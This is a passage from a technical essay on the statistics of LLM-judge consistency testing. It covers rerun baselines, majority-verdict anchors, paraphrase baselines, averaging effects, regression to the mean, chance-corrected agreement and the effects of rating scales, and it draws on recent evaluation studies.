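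In response, they report every result but do not interpret any for which the agreement between repeats is below 0.90. They adopted this rule after a discarded pilot in which a wrongly set parameter lowered the repeat agreement to 0.864 and hid the whole effect. The rule excludes 11 of 98 combinations of judge and task from interpretation, six of them on the coherence task.

This rule is open to objection because it selects judges by repeat agreement, which is also part of the score. A judge whose true repeat agreement is close to 0.90 is more likely to pass if chance raises its measured agreement, which also raises its measured loss. The rule also tends to exclude judges whose measured losses chance has lowered, so it changes which judges the average describes. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and report the averages with and without the rule. Without it, the mean loss on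 coherence falls from 0.181 to 0.158, while the loss on relevance, a task of choosing the better of two passages, rises from 0.034 to 0.039. The other two tasks hardly change, and their main conclusions hold either way.

The rule also seems too blunt. When repeat agreement is low, a difference near zero is hard to interpret, but a large loss is still informative. For `qwen3-14b`'s coherence ratings, repeat agreement was only 78.0%, and agreement after rewording was 57.6%. The 95% interval for the loss runs from 0.144 to 0.264, which is clear evidence that wording matters, but the rule excludes this result. Reporting the repeat agreement and an interval with every difference would give readers the same warning without discarding such cases.

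Two different wordings will almost never produce exactly the same probabilities, so the expected loss is nearly always above zero, and a large enough study will detect it. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore also test whether the average loss exceeds 0.02. Because the loss is a squared difference, an average of 0.02 on yes/no verdicts corresponds to a probability gap of about 0.14 on every item, or to a judge with no random variation changing its verdict on 2% of items.

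### Comparing one run with a majority verdict

The derivations above assume that the flip rate and the baseline each compare one run with another. If a tester instead compares a run on the mutant with a majority verdict on the original, the flip rate no longer matches that baseline.

Weng and colleagues appear to have done this. They made eight calls per item, three with the original policy and one with each of five rewrites. They call the majority of the three original verdicts the item's "anchor verdict". They never state outright that every flip is counted against the anchor, but that is the natural reading, because their appendix describes one type of flip as a departure from the anchor and their budget includes no further call on the original. For rerun disagreement, they instead compare the three original runs with one another in pairs.

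To see the consequence, take the harmless rewrite with p = q = 0.8. The majority of three runs is a success if all three succeed or exactly two do, which has probability 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896. The single run on the rewrite differs from it with probability

0.896 × 0.2 + 0.104 × 0.8 = 0.262.

The rerun disagreement is still 0.32, so the excess flip rate is about −0.058. A rewrite that changes nothing appears to make the judge more stable, because a majority verdict is less noisy than the single verdicts in the baseline.

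For any p, the expected excess for a harmless rewrite is −p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)². This is zero when the judge is certain or equally likely to give either verdict, and reaches its lowest value, −0.0625, when p is about 0.15 or 0.85. Its magnitude is never more than half the rerun disagreement, so the error in a real study depends on how noisy the judge is. In the study by Weng and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts differed between reruns in only 0.7% of comparisons. The expected excess for a harmless rewrite could therefore be at worst about −0.35 percentage points, which is small next to the model's measured excess of 3.6%.

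For GPT-5.6-sol, which had a rerun disagreement of 6.3%, a harmless rewrite could score as low as about −3.2 points. The model's measured excess was −0.8%, which Weng and colleagues interpret as no excess flips. If they did count flips against the majority verdict, that figure is also compatible with a small real effect hidden by the mismatch. The mismatch can also raise the score on items where a rewrite reverses the judge's preferred verdict, because using a majority verdict on the original makes such reversals show up more often.

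More reruns would not solve this. With six runs on the original and ties split evenly, the harmless rewrite at p = 0.8 would score about −0.085 instead of −0.058, because the majority would be even less noisy. When Weng and colleagues repeated their analysis with six reruns, the pooled excess fell by between 0.2 and 0.8 points for three of the four judges and rose by 0.1 for the fourth. A majority anchor would lower the figures in this way, but changes this small could easily be chance.

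Their appendix proves that the estimate is unbiased, but the proof doesn't cover comparison with a majority. The underlying formal definition also assumes that the original and the rewrite share the same random draw, but separate calls to a model don't. With a shared draw, a harmless rewrite would never flip a verdict, so subtracting the rerun disagreement would give −0.32 at p = 0.8.

A tester can avoid the mismatch by comparing the run on the rewrite with each of the three original runs and averaging the results. This needs no extra calls and gives an ordinary one-run flip rate. A second run on each rewrite would also let the tester use both versions in the baseline.

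### Can one clean verdict remove the noise?

Some studies have no rerun baseline in their main measure. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four judges responses to questions that invite a stereotype, and asked which of two people each response supported, with "None" as a third option. They added typos, informal spelling and similar surface noise to the responses and counted how often each judge's verdict changed. The baseline was each judge's single verdict on the clean text. They write that this baseline "factors out that instability", meaning the judges' inconsistency on clean text.

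Comparing each judge's verdicts on the responses with typos to its own verdicts on the clean ones keeps differences between judges from being counted as effects of the typos. On the clean responses, Llama 3.1 8B chose the second person about twice as often as the first, while Gemma 4 12B chose the first slightly more often.

It does not remove variation between runs. The judge with p = q = 0.8 would still change its verdict in 32% of comparisons between one clean run and one noisy run, because the clean verdict is also a random draw and adds to the disagreement.

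For three of the four judges, this probably makes little difference. The researchers ran them locally and always took the most probable continuation, so a rerun on the same text should nearly always give the same verdict. When p is 0 or 1, reruns never disagree, so there is nothing to subtract. The way these judges generate verdicts, rather than the clean baseline, keeps rerun disagreement out of the measurement.

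GPT-5.4, the fourth judge, is a closed model, so this protection doesn't apply. At the noise level that Ryu and colleagues consider realistic, it changed between 1.7% and 2.1% of its verdicts across the five kinds of noise, while Llama's rate ranged from 4.3% for damaged punctuation to 12.3% for all the noise combined. Rerun disagreement alone would produce a nearly constant rate like GPT-5.4's. Weng and colleagues found that two other GPT models disagreed with themselves in more than 6% of comparisons on a different task, even with the randomness setting at zero. GPT-5.4's flips may still come from the typos, but only reruns of the clean text could show how many do.

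Variation between runs cannot explain the paper's central finding, that surface noise turned "None" into a choice of one person far more often than the reverse, by up to 120 times. With unchanged probabilities, a judge is as likely to go from "None" to a name as from a name to "None", so rerun disagreement would pull the ratio towards one to one. This complicates a secondary finding, that the imbalance shrinks towards parity in more robust judges. If most of their few flips were rerun disagreement, the two directions would be nearly equal anyway.

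### Reruns or neutral paraphrases as the baseline

Reruns show how much disagreement appears when the input doesn't change. But a mutation always changes some words, and almost any change of wording may affect a judge's verdict. If verdicts change more often after a particular kind of edit than between reruns, the tester still doesn't know whether the effect is specific to that kind of edit or would follow any rewording.

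*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in tests of bias. A common test swaps a patient's gender in a medical question and counts how often a model's answer changes. On 919 questions where gender should not matter, an 8-billion-parameter model changed 14.9% of its answers after the swap, and 14.1% when one sentence was paraphrased instead of the swap. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% figure is poor evidence that the model reacts to gender in particular.

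They also compared the two baselines directly. Two Llama models answered three yes/no questions about each of 100 patient descriptions, such as whether the patient could manage at home. The researchers swapped or removed the patient's gender, or added uncertain or colourful language. This gave 24 combinations of edit, question and model. In 14 of the 24, the edit had a larger effect than the variation between ten reruns of each prompt. But 12 of those 14 effects were no longer significant when the baseline was a neutral paraphrase.

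A baseline paraphrase has to match the edit in size, because heavier paraphrasing can change more answers. When the researchers paraphrased 5% of the tokens (words or pieces of words), the smaller Llama model changed 6% of its answers about managing at home. When they paraphrased 60%, it changed 14%. Colourful language changed the larger model's answers to the same question 10 percentage points more often than an added irrelevant sentence did, but only 2 points more often than a paraphrase of matching size.

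The choice of baseline depends on the kind of edit as well as its size. In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) compared five kinds of edit that should leave an agent's answer unchanged. Paraphrases and synonyms changed the answer 19.69 percentage points more often than reordering, reformatting or adding irrelevant sentences, even when the edits altered a similar amount of text. The same mutation could therefore look harmful compared with reformatting but harmless compared with paraphrasing.

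Paraphrases can also change the meaning by accident. Yang and colleagues point out that even small wording changes in a medical description can shift its emphasis. If the baseline paraphrases change the meaning, the baseline is too high, and a real effect has to be larger to be detected. With only 100 descriptions, their tests could also miss modest effects, so the 12 results that lost significance do not prove that the edits had no effect beyond rewording.

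Reruns are normally the right baseline for a judge's consistency score. The mutant is meant to be a neutral rewrite, so subtracting the effect of other neutral rewrites would remove the effect the tester wants to measure. If a judge changed 5% of its verdicts between reruns and 15% after any trivial edit, its excess disagreement against a paraphrase baseline would be about zero, even though it is clearly sensitive to wording.

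A tester needs a paraphrase baseline to attribute a judge's inconsistency to a particular feature of the input. Suppose a judge changes 5% of its verdicts when rerun on identical inputs and 15% when someone renames the variables. The 10-point difference is evidence that the judge is inconsistent. To claim that it is especially sensitive to variable names, the tester would also have to show that renaming changes more verdicts than other harmless edits of the same size. If those edits change at least 15% of verdicts too, the results don't support that claim.

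## How does averaging change what the score says?

In the worked example, the judge averages 5.4 successes per program on both the originals and the mutants, because the 40-point changes in pairs D and E cancel. Comparing these averages therefore shows no difference, but averaging the size of the change within each pair gives 16 percentage points.

The average size of the changes is never smaller than the size of the average change, and the two are equal only if no two pairs move in opposite directions. For squared gaps, the difference has a simple form:

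mean of the squared gaps = (mean gap)² + variance of the gaps.

Comparing averages can detect only the first term on the right. In the example this term is zero, so the uncorrected squared gap of 0.064 comes entirely from the variance.

### Changes in opposite directions

Weber, Bruni and Hupkes point out in *The ICL Consistency Test* (2023) that a model can be equally accurate under two wordings of an instruction but be right about different items. If yes/no verdicts are right on 60% of items under each wording, the two sets of verdicts could disagree on anywhere from none to 80% of the items. Zhou, Savova and Wang give an example of the upper limit in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), where two trained copies of a model are both 60% accurate but disagree on 80% of items.

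Changes in a judge's verdicts can also cancel out. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 Arena-Hard prompts. The judge saw each pair of answers in both orders, and the average of its two verdicts determined whether the prompt counted as a win, a tie or a loss for the first model. Three identical runs, with the randomness setting at zero, gave overall scores of 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50 out of 100. Between any two runs, about 21% of the prompts changed outcome. From the first run to the second, 56 prompts moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so most of the changes cancelled out in the overall score.

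Yorke then told the judge to put accuracy first. The overall score fell by only 0.49 points, but 26.9% of prompts changed outcome, 6.7 percentage points more than the average rerun disagreement of the two set-ups. The new instruction changed the judge's criteria, so the judge may be right to change some verdicts. But a tester who looked only at the overall score would have missed a real change in how the judge decides.

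*Same Question, Different Answers* reports a more extreme case, for a model that answers questions. On one test, Qwen-3 1.7B had the same accuracy on the original questions as in a majority vote over all their wordings, yet the two results differed on 23.12% of questions. The paper attributes this to offsetting errors, which is probably only part of the explanation. It classified answers as "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted", and a switch between the last two can't affect accuracy. For example, on a different test, a smaller Qwen-3 model got nothing right under either method, but the results still differed on 9.13% of questions.

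### Majority voting before comparison

A tester can also average within each version by taking the majority verdict over its runs, then compare the two majorities. This reduces each success rate to a yes or a no. With enough runs, a mutation that lowers the success probability from 0.55 to 0.45 reverses the majority verdict, so a shift of 10 percentage points counts as a full flip. A mutation that raises the probability from 0.55 to 0.95 counts as no change, even though the shift is four times as large.

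Neither version of pair C has a majority verdict, because each had five successes in ten runs. The flip rate for the worked example is 0.4 if the tester treats a tie as a separate outcome or always assigns it to the same label. The rate is 0.5 if the tester drops pair C, and 0.5 on average if the tester breaks each version's tie with a separate coin toss. An odd number of runs avoids ties when the only possible verdicts are yes and no.

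Majority voting removes much of the noise in clear cases but very little in close ones. If a judge succeeds 80% of the time on both versions, single verdicts differ in 32% of comparisons, but majorities of eleven runs differ in only about 2%. If it succeeds 55% of the time on both, single verdicts differ in 49.5% of comparisons and majorities in 46%. Yagubyan found that a majority of eleven runs was enough, on average, to match the verdict from fifty runs with 95% probability, but the closest questions need far more runs than that average.

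Yorke's reruns show the same concentration of changes in close calls. The outcome changed between identical runs for 43.4% of prompts where a separate run had rated the two answers equal, but for only about 5% where that run had shown one of the two strongest preferences.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) ran Jev, a model that returns the probability that an answer meets a criterion, five times on the same items. Under one way of asking the question, the probability changed at least once for about 64% of items, but the verdict changed for only 3.3%. Every item whose verdict changed had a mean probability within 0.1 of one half. Verdicts therefore hide most small changes in probability and exaggerate the few that cross the threshold.

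Medical researchers face the same problem when they sort patients into "responders" and "non-responders". *Interindividual Variability in Functional Food Clinical Trials* objects that this discards information and draws an artificial line between people just above and just below the cutoff. It recommends analysing the original measurements unless the cutoff is independently justified. For a judge, a majority cutoff is justified if its users will act on majority verdicts. Otherwise, comparing the success counts is better.

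### The mean of ratios and the ratio of means

A ratio score can change depending on whether the tester divides before or after averaging. In the worked example, the ratio of the two mean success rates is 1, but the mean of the per-pair ratios m/s, leaving out B, is 1.125.

The two results differ because they weight the pairs differently. The mean of ratios weights every pair equally. The ratio of means also averages the per-pair ratios, but weights each by the pair's number of successes on the original, so A has a weight of 10 and E a weight of 4. B has no successes on either side, so it adds nothing.

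The mean of the ratios and the ratio of the means can differ even when every pair moves in the same direction. Suppose one pair falls from ten successes to nine and another from two to one. The mean of the ratios is 0.7, because the pairs kept 90% and 50% of their successes. The ratio of the means is 10/12, or about 0.83, because the judge kept ten of its twelve successes overall. Either figure can be useful, but a paper has to state which it reports. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) lists each model's ratio in a table and notes that the "Mean" row is a ratio of means.

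Plain differences also depend on how the average is weighted. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026) measured how much accuracy content-moderation models lose when someone disguises the characters in a Chinese text. The loss was 6.1 points when averaged over the rows for the test conditions and 5.0 points when all the evaluations were pooled.

### Following up only the correct verdicts

Suppose a judge has a 70% chance of being right on every item, whether original or mutated. It judges each original once, and the tester then tries mutants of only the items it got right. The judge is right on 70% of these mutants, so it seems to have lost 30% of its correct verdicts. If the tester instead tried mutants of the items the judge got wrong, 70% of the wrong verdicts would become right. Over the whole set, 21% of items go from right to wrong and 21% go from wrong to right, so accuracy stays at 70%.

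This is regression to the mean. Some of the first verdicts were right by luck and may not be right on the next run. A guide for epidemiologists, *Regression to the mean* (2005), explains that the effect is more noticeable when measurements are noisier and when researchers follow up only the subjects they selected by a first measurement. Both conditions hold for a judge that evaluates each original once.

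Choosing items by a majority of ten runs reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it. In the worked example, originals A and D succeed in most runs, and their mean success rate falls from 0.9 to 0.7 on the mutants. Originals B and E fail in most runs, and their mean success rate rises from 0.2 to 0.4. Renaming therefore looks harmful in the first group and helpful in the second, although the success rate over all five pairs is 0.54 on both the originals and the mutants.

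*Beyond the Mean* (2026) found this pattern when it compared models within the Llama and Qwen families item by item. Accuracy mostly rose on questions where it started low and mostly fell where it started high. But regression to the mean alone does not explain why Llama 3.1 got worse in physics and better in law, while Qwen 3 did the opposite.

Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, use a robustness score that includes this selection. They ask a model each question, keep the questions it answers correctly, and calculate the share of correct answers on three rewritten versions of each. They exclude the other questions to prevent "trivially high scores for consistently-wrong models". This is a sensible aim, since a judge that is always wrong gets a perfect closeness score, but the robustness score also penalises a model for ordinary variation between runs.

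If the rewriting has no effect and every rewrite is available, the expected score is roughly

(mean of p²)/(mean of p),

where p is the success probability on each question. A model with p = 0.7 on every question scores 0.49/0.7 = 0.7. A model that is always right on 70% of questions and always wrong on the rest scores 0.7/0.7 = 1. The two are equally accurate, and the rewriting affects neither of them.

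Şenol and colleagues sampled answers with a randomness setting of 0.7, so the answers probably varied substantially. Phi-2, the weakest model they tested, had a robustness score of 0.609. It also gave the same answer in only 49% of comparisons between repeats of an unchanged question, so noise could account for much of its apparent fragility.

The tester can solve this problem by using one run on each original to choose the items, then comparing new runs on those originals with runs on their mutants. For the judge that is right 70% of the time, both sets of runs then give 70%, and the apparent loss disappears. A statistics tutorial, Scientifically Sound's *More on regression to the mean* (2018), recommends the same design for studies of people. Yorke likewise took each prompt's margin from a run that was not used to count the changes. Şenol and colleagues already collect three answers to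 each original question and use only the first for selection, so they could use the other two for the comparison without extra runs.

Removing randomness from the model's output doesn't fully solve the problem. *Same Question, Different Answers* used deterministic settings and found larger failures among questions that models had first answered correctly. The changes in wording did cause the changed answers, but some of those questions were first answered correctly because their original wording happened to suit the model. We'd therefore expect losses on the paraphrases even if the paraphrases were no harder overall.

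### Stable benchmarks and unstable verdicts

Averaging over many items also helps by reducing independent variation between runs. If a judge decides 500 items by fair coin tosses, its overall approval rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of only about 2.2 percentage points. But averaging does not reduce a shift that affects every item in the same direction. If a new wording makes the judge 5 points more lenient on every item, the mean rises by 5 points however many items there are.

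In *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured both levels for judges that score programs from 0 to 5. They ran three judging methods five times on the same programs, all with Gemini 2.5 Flash. ICE-Score uses a single prompt, CodeJudge looks for faults before scoring, and CodeVisionary uses tools and then has several judges discuss the program.

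| Method | Agreement between runs on single programs | Rank correlation with expert scores (mean ± standard deviation over runs) |
|---|---|---|
| ICE-Score | 0.87 | 0.40 ± 0.02 |
| CodeJudge | 0.74 | 0.30 ± 0.01 |
| CodeVisionary | 0.52 | 0.34 ± 0.02 |

The agreement figures are Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. CodeVisionary's scores for individual programs varied far more from run to run than ICE-Score's, but its correlation with the expert scores was just as steady. The programs were the same in every run, so these results show the effect of noise, not of rewriting. The correlations are also fairly low, and noise in the individual scores may have lowered them in every run.

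How much this noise changes a ranking depends on the judge and on how close the models' scores are. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran three benchmarks ten times each with the randomness setting at zero. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, about 5% of individual verdicts changed on two of the benchmarks, yet the same models made up the top three, top five and so on every time. With noisier Claude Sonnet judges, the top three or top five changed in about half of the comparisons between runs of the same judge. In Yorke's experiment, three identical runs placed the same model 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28, because several of its neighbours had almost the same score.

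Comparing two systems therefore requires only a stable average, provided the gap between them is clearly larger than the change between runs. Individual verdicts must be stable for other uses, such as labelling which of two answers a model should learn to prefer, flagging answers for safety review, and listing the prompts on which a new version does worse. Yorke suggests these uses but did not test them. In the study, the judge reversed its verdict on one programming prompt when Yorke repeated the run three months later. It had first given a decisive win to a program that failed all three examples in the prompt, over one that passed them all.

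One run per version is especially weak evidence that particular prompts have started failing. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), a paper on updates to commercial models, cites a study in which single runs missed 42% of the items that had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those that had not.

Wang and colleagues advise developers to use judges to rank programs, not to accept every program above a fixed score. Their reason is bias, since the judges' mean scores were 20% to 53% below the experts'. But ranking isn't always done at the benchmark level. A developer who asks a judge to pick the best of three programs for one task relies on three individual scores, and with a method as variable as CodeVisionary, the choice could easily change from one run to the next.

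### Averages over tasks and kinds of mutation

An average can also combine very different results. *SecJev* (2026) paraphrased 100 questions from each of 14 tasks to test models that make security decisions. Across models of four sizes, paraphrasing lowered overall accuracy by less than one percentage point, and at least 95% of answers stayed the same. But on one task about manipulated vehicle data, only 77% of the largest model's answers stayed the same, although its accuracy changed by only one point. The smallest model's accuracy fell by six points on one task and seven on another. These losses amount to 13 of the 1,400 questions, so they could lower its overall accuracy by only 0.93 points.

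Averaging across kinds of mutation can hide a large effect from one kind. If nine kinds change no verdicts and a tenth changes 30%, the average flip rate is 3%. That figure is a fair summary for someone who expects all ten kinds to occur equally often. It is misleading if whoever writes the text can choose the wording, because they can always use the tenth kind.

Yorke's results show how unrepresentative such an average can be. Across seven changes to the judge's instructions, the share of changed outcomes exceeded rerun disagreement by 19.6 points on average. The excess was 3.8 to 7.9 points for the three changes that let the judge reason before its verdict, and 23.6 to 35.0 points for the four that asked for the label alone.

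Weber and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting chance-corrected agreement for each prompt feature they varied, as well as the average. Agreement was fairly high when they changed the balance of labels among the worked examples, but much lower when they switched between two groups of equivalent instructions.

When a tester measures many kinds of mutation with few runs and reports only the one that looks worst, that result is probably partly due to chance. New runs give a fairer estimate, as they do for items chosen for their first verdict.

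A failed mutation can also lower an average, because Şenol and colleagues count a rewrite as zero if their software could not produce it. If one of a question's three versions is missing, a model that answers the other two correctly gets 0.67, the same as a model that had all three and got one wrong. Separate scores for each kind of mutation, with the number of usable mutants, would distinguish the two cases.

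### What to publish beside the mean

The worked example has a mean closeness of 0.84, but so would a test in which one pair moved by 80 points and four didn't move. Only the distribution of the per-pair gaps distinguishes these cases. The signed gaps also show whether large changes went in opposite directions, as in D and E. For a large test, a histogram of the signed gaps gives the same information.

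When each version has a single verdict, the equivalent is to count the changes in each direction. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) does this for judges that identify the step at which an AI agent made its error. After a model paraphrased the agent's reasoning at that step, GPT-4.1 identified the correct step in 178 of 285 records, up from 174. The paper reports this as a change of 1.40 points (95% interval −2.15 to 4.91). It also counts the predictions that went from right to wrong, went from wrong to right, or stayed on the same step. These counts matter because a net gain of four could come from four gains and no losses, or from forty gains and thirty-six losses.

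The spread of the gaps also includes noise. If a judge decides by a fair coin toss on both versions, ten runs on each will produce a gap of four or more successes in about 11.5% of pairs. A tester can show how much spread to expect from noise by running each original twenty times, splitting the runs into two groups of ten, and plotting the gaps between the groups next to the gaps between originals and mutants.

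## How do the rating scale and the range of the score change its meaning?

A consistency score of 0.6 can be close to the worst possible result. One common score is the share of runs that return the most frequent answer. With two labels, that share is always at least 0.5. In pair C of the worked example, the judge approves each version half the time, so both versions score 0.5. The mutant in pair D gets four "yes" and six "no" verdicts, so it scores 0.6.

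A small number of runs raises the score. Five verdicts with two labels can split no more evenly than three to two, so the minimum score is 0.6, and a judge that tosses a fair coin averages about 0.69. The same judge averages 0.62 with ten runs and 0.56 with fifty. Extra labels lower the minimum, to one third for three labels and one fifth for five. To compare scores with different minimums, a tester can subtract the minimum from each score and divide by the distance between the minimum and 1. With two labels and ten runs, the minimum is 0.5, so a score of 0.6 becomes 0.2.

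Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, compared the most-common-answer score, using five runs per question, with accuracy. When models predicted the emoji in a tweet, the score exceeded accuracy by 0.53 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.39 for GPT-4o, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that the models were consistently wrong. But some gap is expected because the correct answer can't be more common than the most common answer, so the score can't fall below accuracy if both come from the same runs. The models also gave at least two different answers to more than half of the questions, so a score that required all five runs to match would be below 0.5.

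### Agreement by chance

A judge that says "yes" to nearly everything will nearly always agree with itself, even if its few rejections are random. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives the example of two raters who both use the same one of two labels 95% of the time. If their choices are independent, they still agree in 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of cases.

Cohen's kappa is a measure that corrects for this. If a is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance, then

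kappa = (a − e)/(1 − e).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose a judge gives one verdict on each of 100 programs and one on a mutant of each. It rejects five originals and five mutants, but rejects both versions of only two programs. The verdicts therefore differ on six programs, so the agreement is 94%. The agreement expected by chance is 90.5%, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. For a judge that approves half the programs and also reaches 94% agreement, the agreement expected by chance is 50% and kappa is 0.88.

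Weng and colleagues point out that correcting for chance does not correct for noise. In the worked example, the judge approves 54% of runs on both the originals and the mutants, so the chance agreement e is about 0.503. The one-run agreement of 0.676 gives a kappa of 0.35, which looks poor. But the rerun agreement of 0.711 gives a kappa of only 0.42, so most of the shortfall from 1 would remain even if renaming the variables had no effect.

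Kappa also depends on the mix of items. All five programs in the worked example are correct, so a perfect judge would approve every one, and its kappa would be undefined (0/0). When nearly all items call for the same verdict, a few disagreements can lower kappa a lot. For this reason, Weng and colleagues did not report kappa for their annotators, who accepted 97% of the equivalent rewrites. A tester who reports kappa should therefore also report the raw agreement and how often the judge used each label.

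With more than two runs, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance and can give small differences in ratings less weight than large ones. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three judges three times on conversations in which the judge chose one of two models or declared a tie. The most consistent judge, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs in 61.3% of cases. Its alpha was 0.563, below the 0.8 that Haldar and Hockenmaier treat as the threshold for good agreement. They also tried up to ten runs and found no significant effect on alpha, which makes sense because alpha depends on how often pairs of runs differ.

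### Best minus worst

Other scores change with the number of runs even when the judge stays the same. *SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026) uses such a score for models that write code for cloud infrastructure. Each model attempts each task five times, and its score on the task is 1 minus the difference between its best and worst results. When an attempt either passes or fails, the score is 1 if all five attempts have the same result and 0 otherwise.

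If a judge succeeds with probability p on each run, the chance that all n runs agree is pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.9, this is about 0.59 with five runs and 0.35 with ten. Results are therefore comparable only between studies with the same number of runs, as with the all-runs scores.

The score is also high for models that always fail. Llama 3.1 405B never solved 87 of the 100 tasks, so its score must be at least 0.87. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 41 tasks at least once, with 144 successes in 500 attempts. At most 25 of those tasks can have five successes, so even with the 59 tasks it never solved, its score cannot exceed 0.84. The much weaker model therefore scores as more consistent because it failed most of the tasks every time.

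### Rating scales and collapsed ratings

Exact agreement is harder to reach on a scale of 1 to 5 than on a yes-or-no label. Suppose a judge rates an original 4 in half the runs and 5 in the other half, and does the same for its mutant. A single rating of the original then matches a single rating of the mutant half the time. If the tester counts any rating of 4 or more as a "yes", the verdicts always match. Collapsing ratings into two labels never lowers agreement, because equal ratings fall on the same side of the cutoff.

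Collapsing ratings into broader categories can hide a real change. If 4 and 5 are merged, a judge that gives every original a 4 and every mutant a 5 has an exact agreement of 0 but a collapsed agreement of 1. The number of labels also affects chance agreement. Random ratings match 20% of the time with five equally common labels and 50% of the time with two. For both reasons, raw flip rates for coherence ratings are not directly comparable with those for yes/no verdicts.

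Asking the judge for a "yes" or "no" is also different from collapsing its ratings into two categories afterwards. Lee, Hong and Thorne (2024), in *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators*, tested four small open models and GPT-3.5 Turbo as judges of harmlessness, helpfulness, factuality and conciseness, with 1,000 items for each criterion. The judges used four scales: 1 to 5, 1 to 10, five grades from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and yes/no. Each judge rated each item five times at a temperature of 1.

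All the judges except Mistral were less consistent between reruns, as measured by alpha, on the verbal and yes/no scales than on the numerical ones. Ratings from 1 to 5 matched ratings from 1 to 10 better than they matched the verbal grades, and yes/no verdicts matched the ten-point ratings poorly on all four criteria. Chance agreement is highest on a yes/no scale, but alpha corrects for this. The models are old and mostly small, so the results are better evidence that the scale can matter than of how much it matters for current judges.

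*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Six newer models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2, rated 5,497 items from six benchmarks. Every scale allowed fractions, so even the shortest could express fine distinctions. The researchers rescaled all scores to between 0 and 1 and calculated the intraclass correlation, which counts a general shift up or down as disagreement.

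The scores agreed closely across scales on sentence similarity, toxicity and moral choices, but much less on the quality of summaries and conversations, especially for weaker judges. Since the randomness setting was 1, some of this disagreement would also appear if a judge used the same scale twice. Twelve graduate students also rated 150 of the items on all three scales. Across all tasks, the models' and students' average scores agreed most on the 0–5 scale and least on the 0–10 scale. This favors the 0–5 scale for matching human scores, though the best scale varied between benchmarks, and each benchmark had only 25 items.

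In a larger experiment, reported in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini rate the same answers on thirteen numerical ranges, some of them unusual, and converted every score to a 0–100 scale. After conversion, 14.2% of the scores differed from the same answer's score on the 0–5 range by more than 10 points, and 5.7% differed by more than 20. Differences of more than 10 points were more common on tasks such as judging writing (19.9%) than on tasks with a checkable answer (11.8%).

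The endpoints had the largest effect. In one comparison, 16.0% of scores differed by more than 10 points on the range from 6 to 7, compared with 81.5% on the range from 6.2 to 7.2. One likely reason is rounding. If a judge rounds the top score on the second range from 7.2 to 7, the converted score is 80 out of 100 instead of 100. Conversion also magnifies small differences on a narrow range. On a range from 0.3 to 0.7, a difference of 0.05 becomes 12.5 points.

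Some of the disagreement is probably unrelated to the range. Kim and colleagues report two separate comparisons for the range from 0.74 to 1.48. On a benchmark of difficult user requests, 28.8% of scores differed by more than 10 points in one comparison and 13.8% in the other.

### Judges that use only part of the scale

Many judges leave much of their scale unused, which is called range compression. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), models scoring essays from 0 to 1,000 on average rated the weakest fifth 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Other judges' scores cluster near the top of the scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that judges often gave preferred answers more than 8 out of 10 and rejected answers only slightly less. On a five-point scale, ties were so common that one judge, InternLM2.5 20B,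 rated the preferred answer higher in only 16.9% of cases.

A judge that keeps its scores within a narrow range can look consistent even if it picks them at random from that range. If it rates everything between 0.45 and 0.55, its scores for an original and a mutant can't differ by more than 0.1, so its closeness is at least 0.9.

Oesterheld met this problem when he compared judges that used randomly generated prompts. Some prompts contained only examples with very low ratings, which could lead the judge to rate everything low and so appear very consistent. To correct for this, he divides the unbiased estimate of the squared gap by the variance of the judge's scores over the whole dataset. The ratio compares how much the judge's score changes between equivalent texts with how much it varies between different ones.

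Suppose rewording moves every score by 0.03 for one judge and by 0.09 for another. The squared gaps are 0.0009 and 0.0081, so the first judge looks nine times as consistent. Dividing each squared gap by the variance of that judge's scores across the dataset can reverse the ranking. If the first judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.03, their variance is 0.0009 and the ratio is 1. If the second judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, their variance is 0.09 and the ratio is 0.09, so the second judge now looks about eleven times as consistent as the first.

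The average squared difference between the scores of two randomly chosen items is twice the variance. A ratio of 2 therefore means that a judge's scores for an original and its mutant are, on average, no closer than its scores for two unrelated items. Dividing by the variance does for numerical scores roughly what kappa does for labels, and it depends on the mix of items in the same way. If all the items are about equally good, an accurate judge will give them similar scores, and the small variance will make the judge look inconsistent.

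Oesterheld himself objects that the ratio favors judges that give extreme scores. Suppose a judge gives half the items 0.2 and half 0.8, for a variance of 0.09. If it gave 0 and 1 instead, the variance would be 0.25, and the same squared gap would produce a ratio almost two-thirds smaller. Giving only 0 or 1 may also make it easier for the judge to repeat a score after rewording, since small changes in its assessment no longer change the score.

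A judge that scores everything between 0.1 and 0.2 can still rank every item correctly, so range compression is not always a fault. Oesterheld measures competence with a ranking error that doesn't penalise compression. If users need only the ranking, a tester can compare the order of the originals with the order of the mutants.

### Adding answers from opposite prompts

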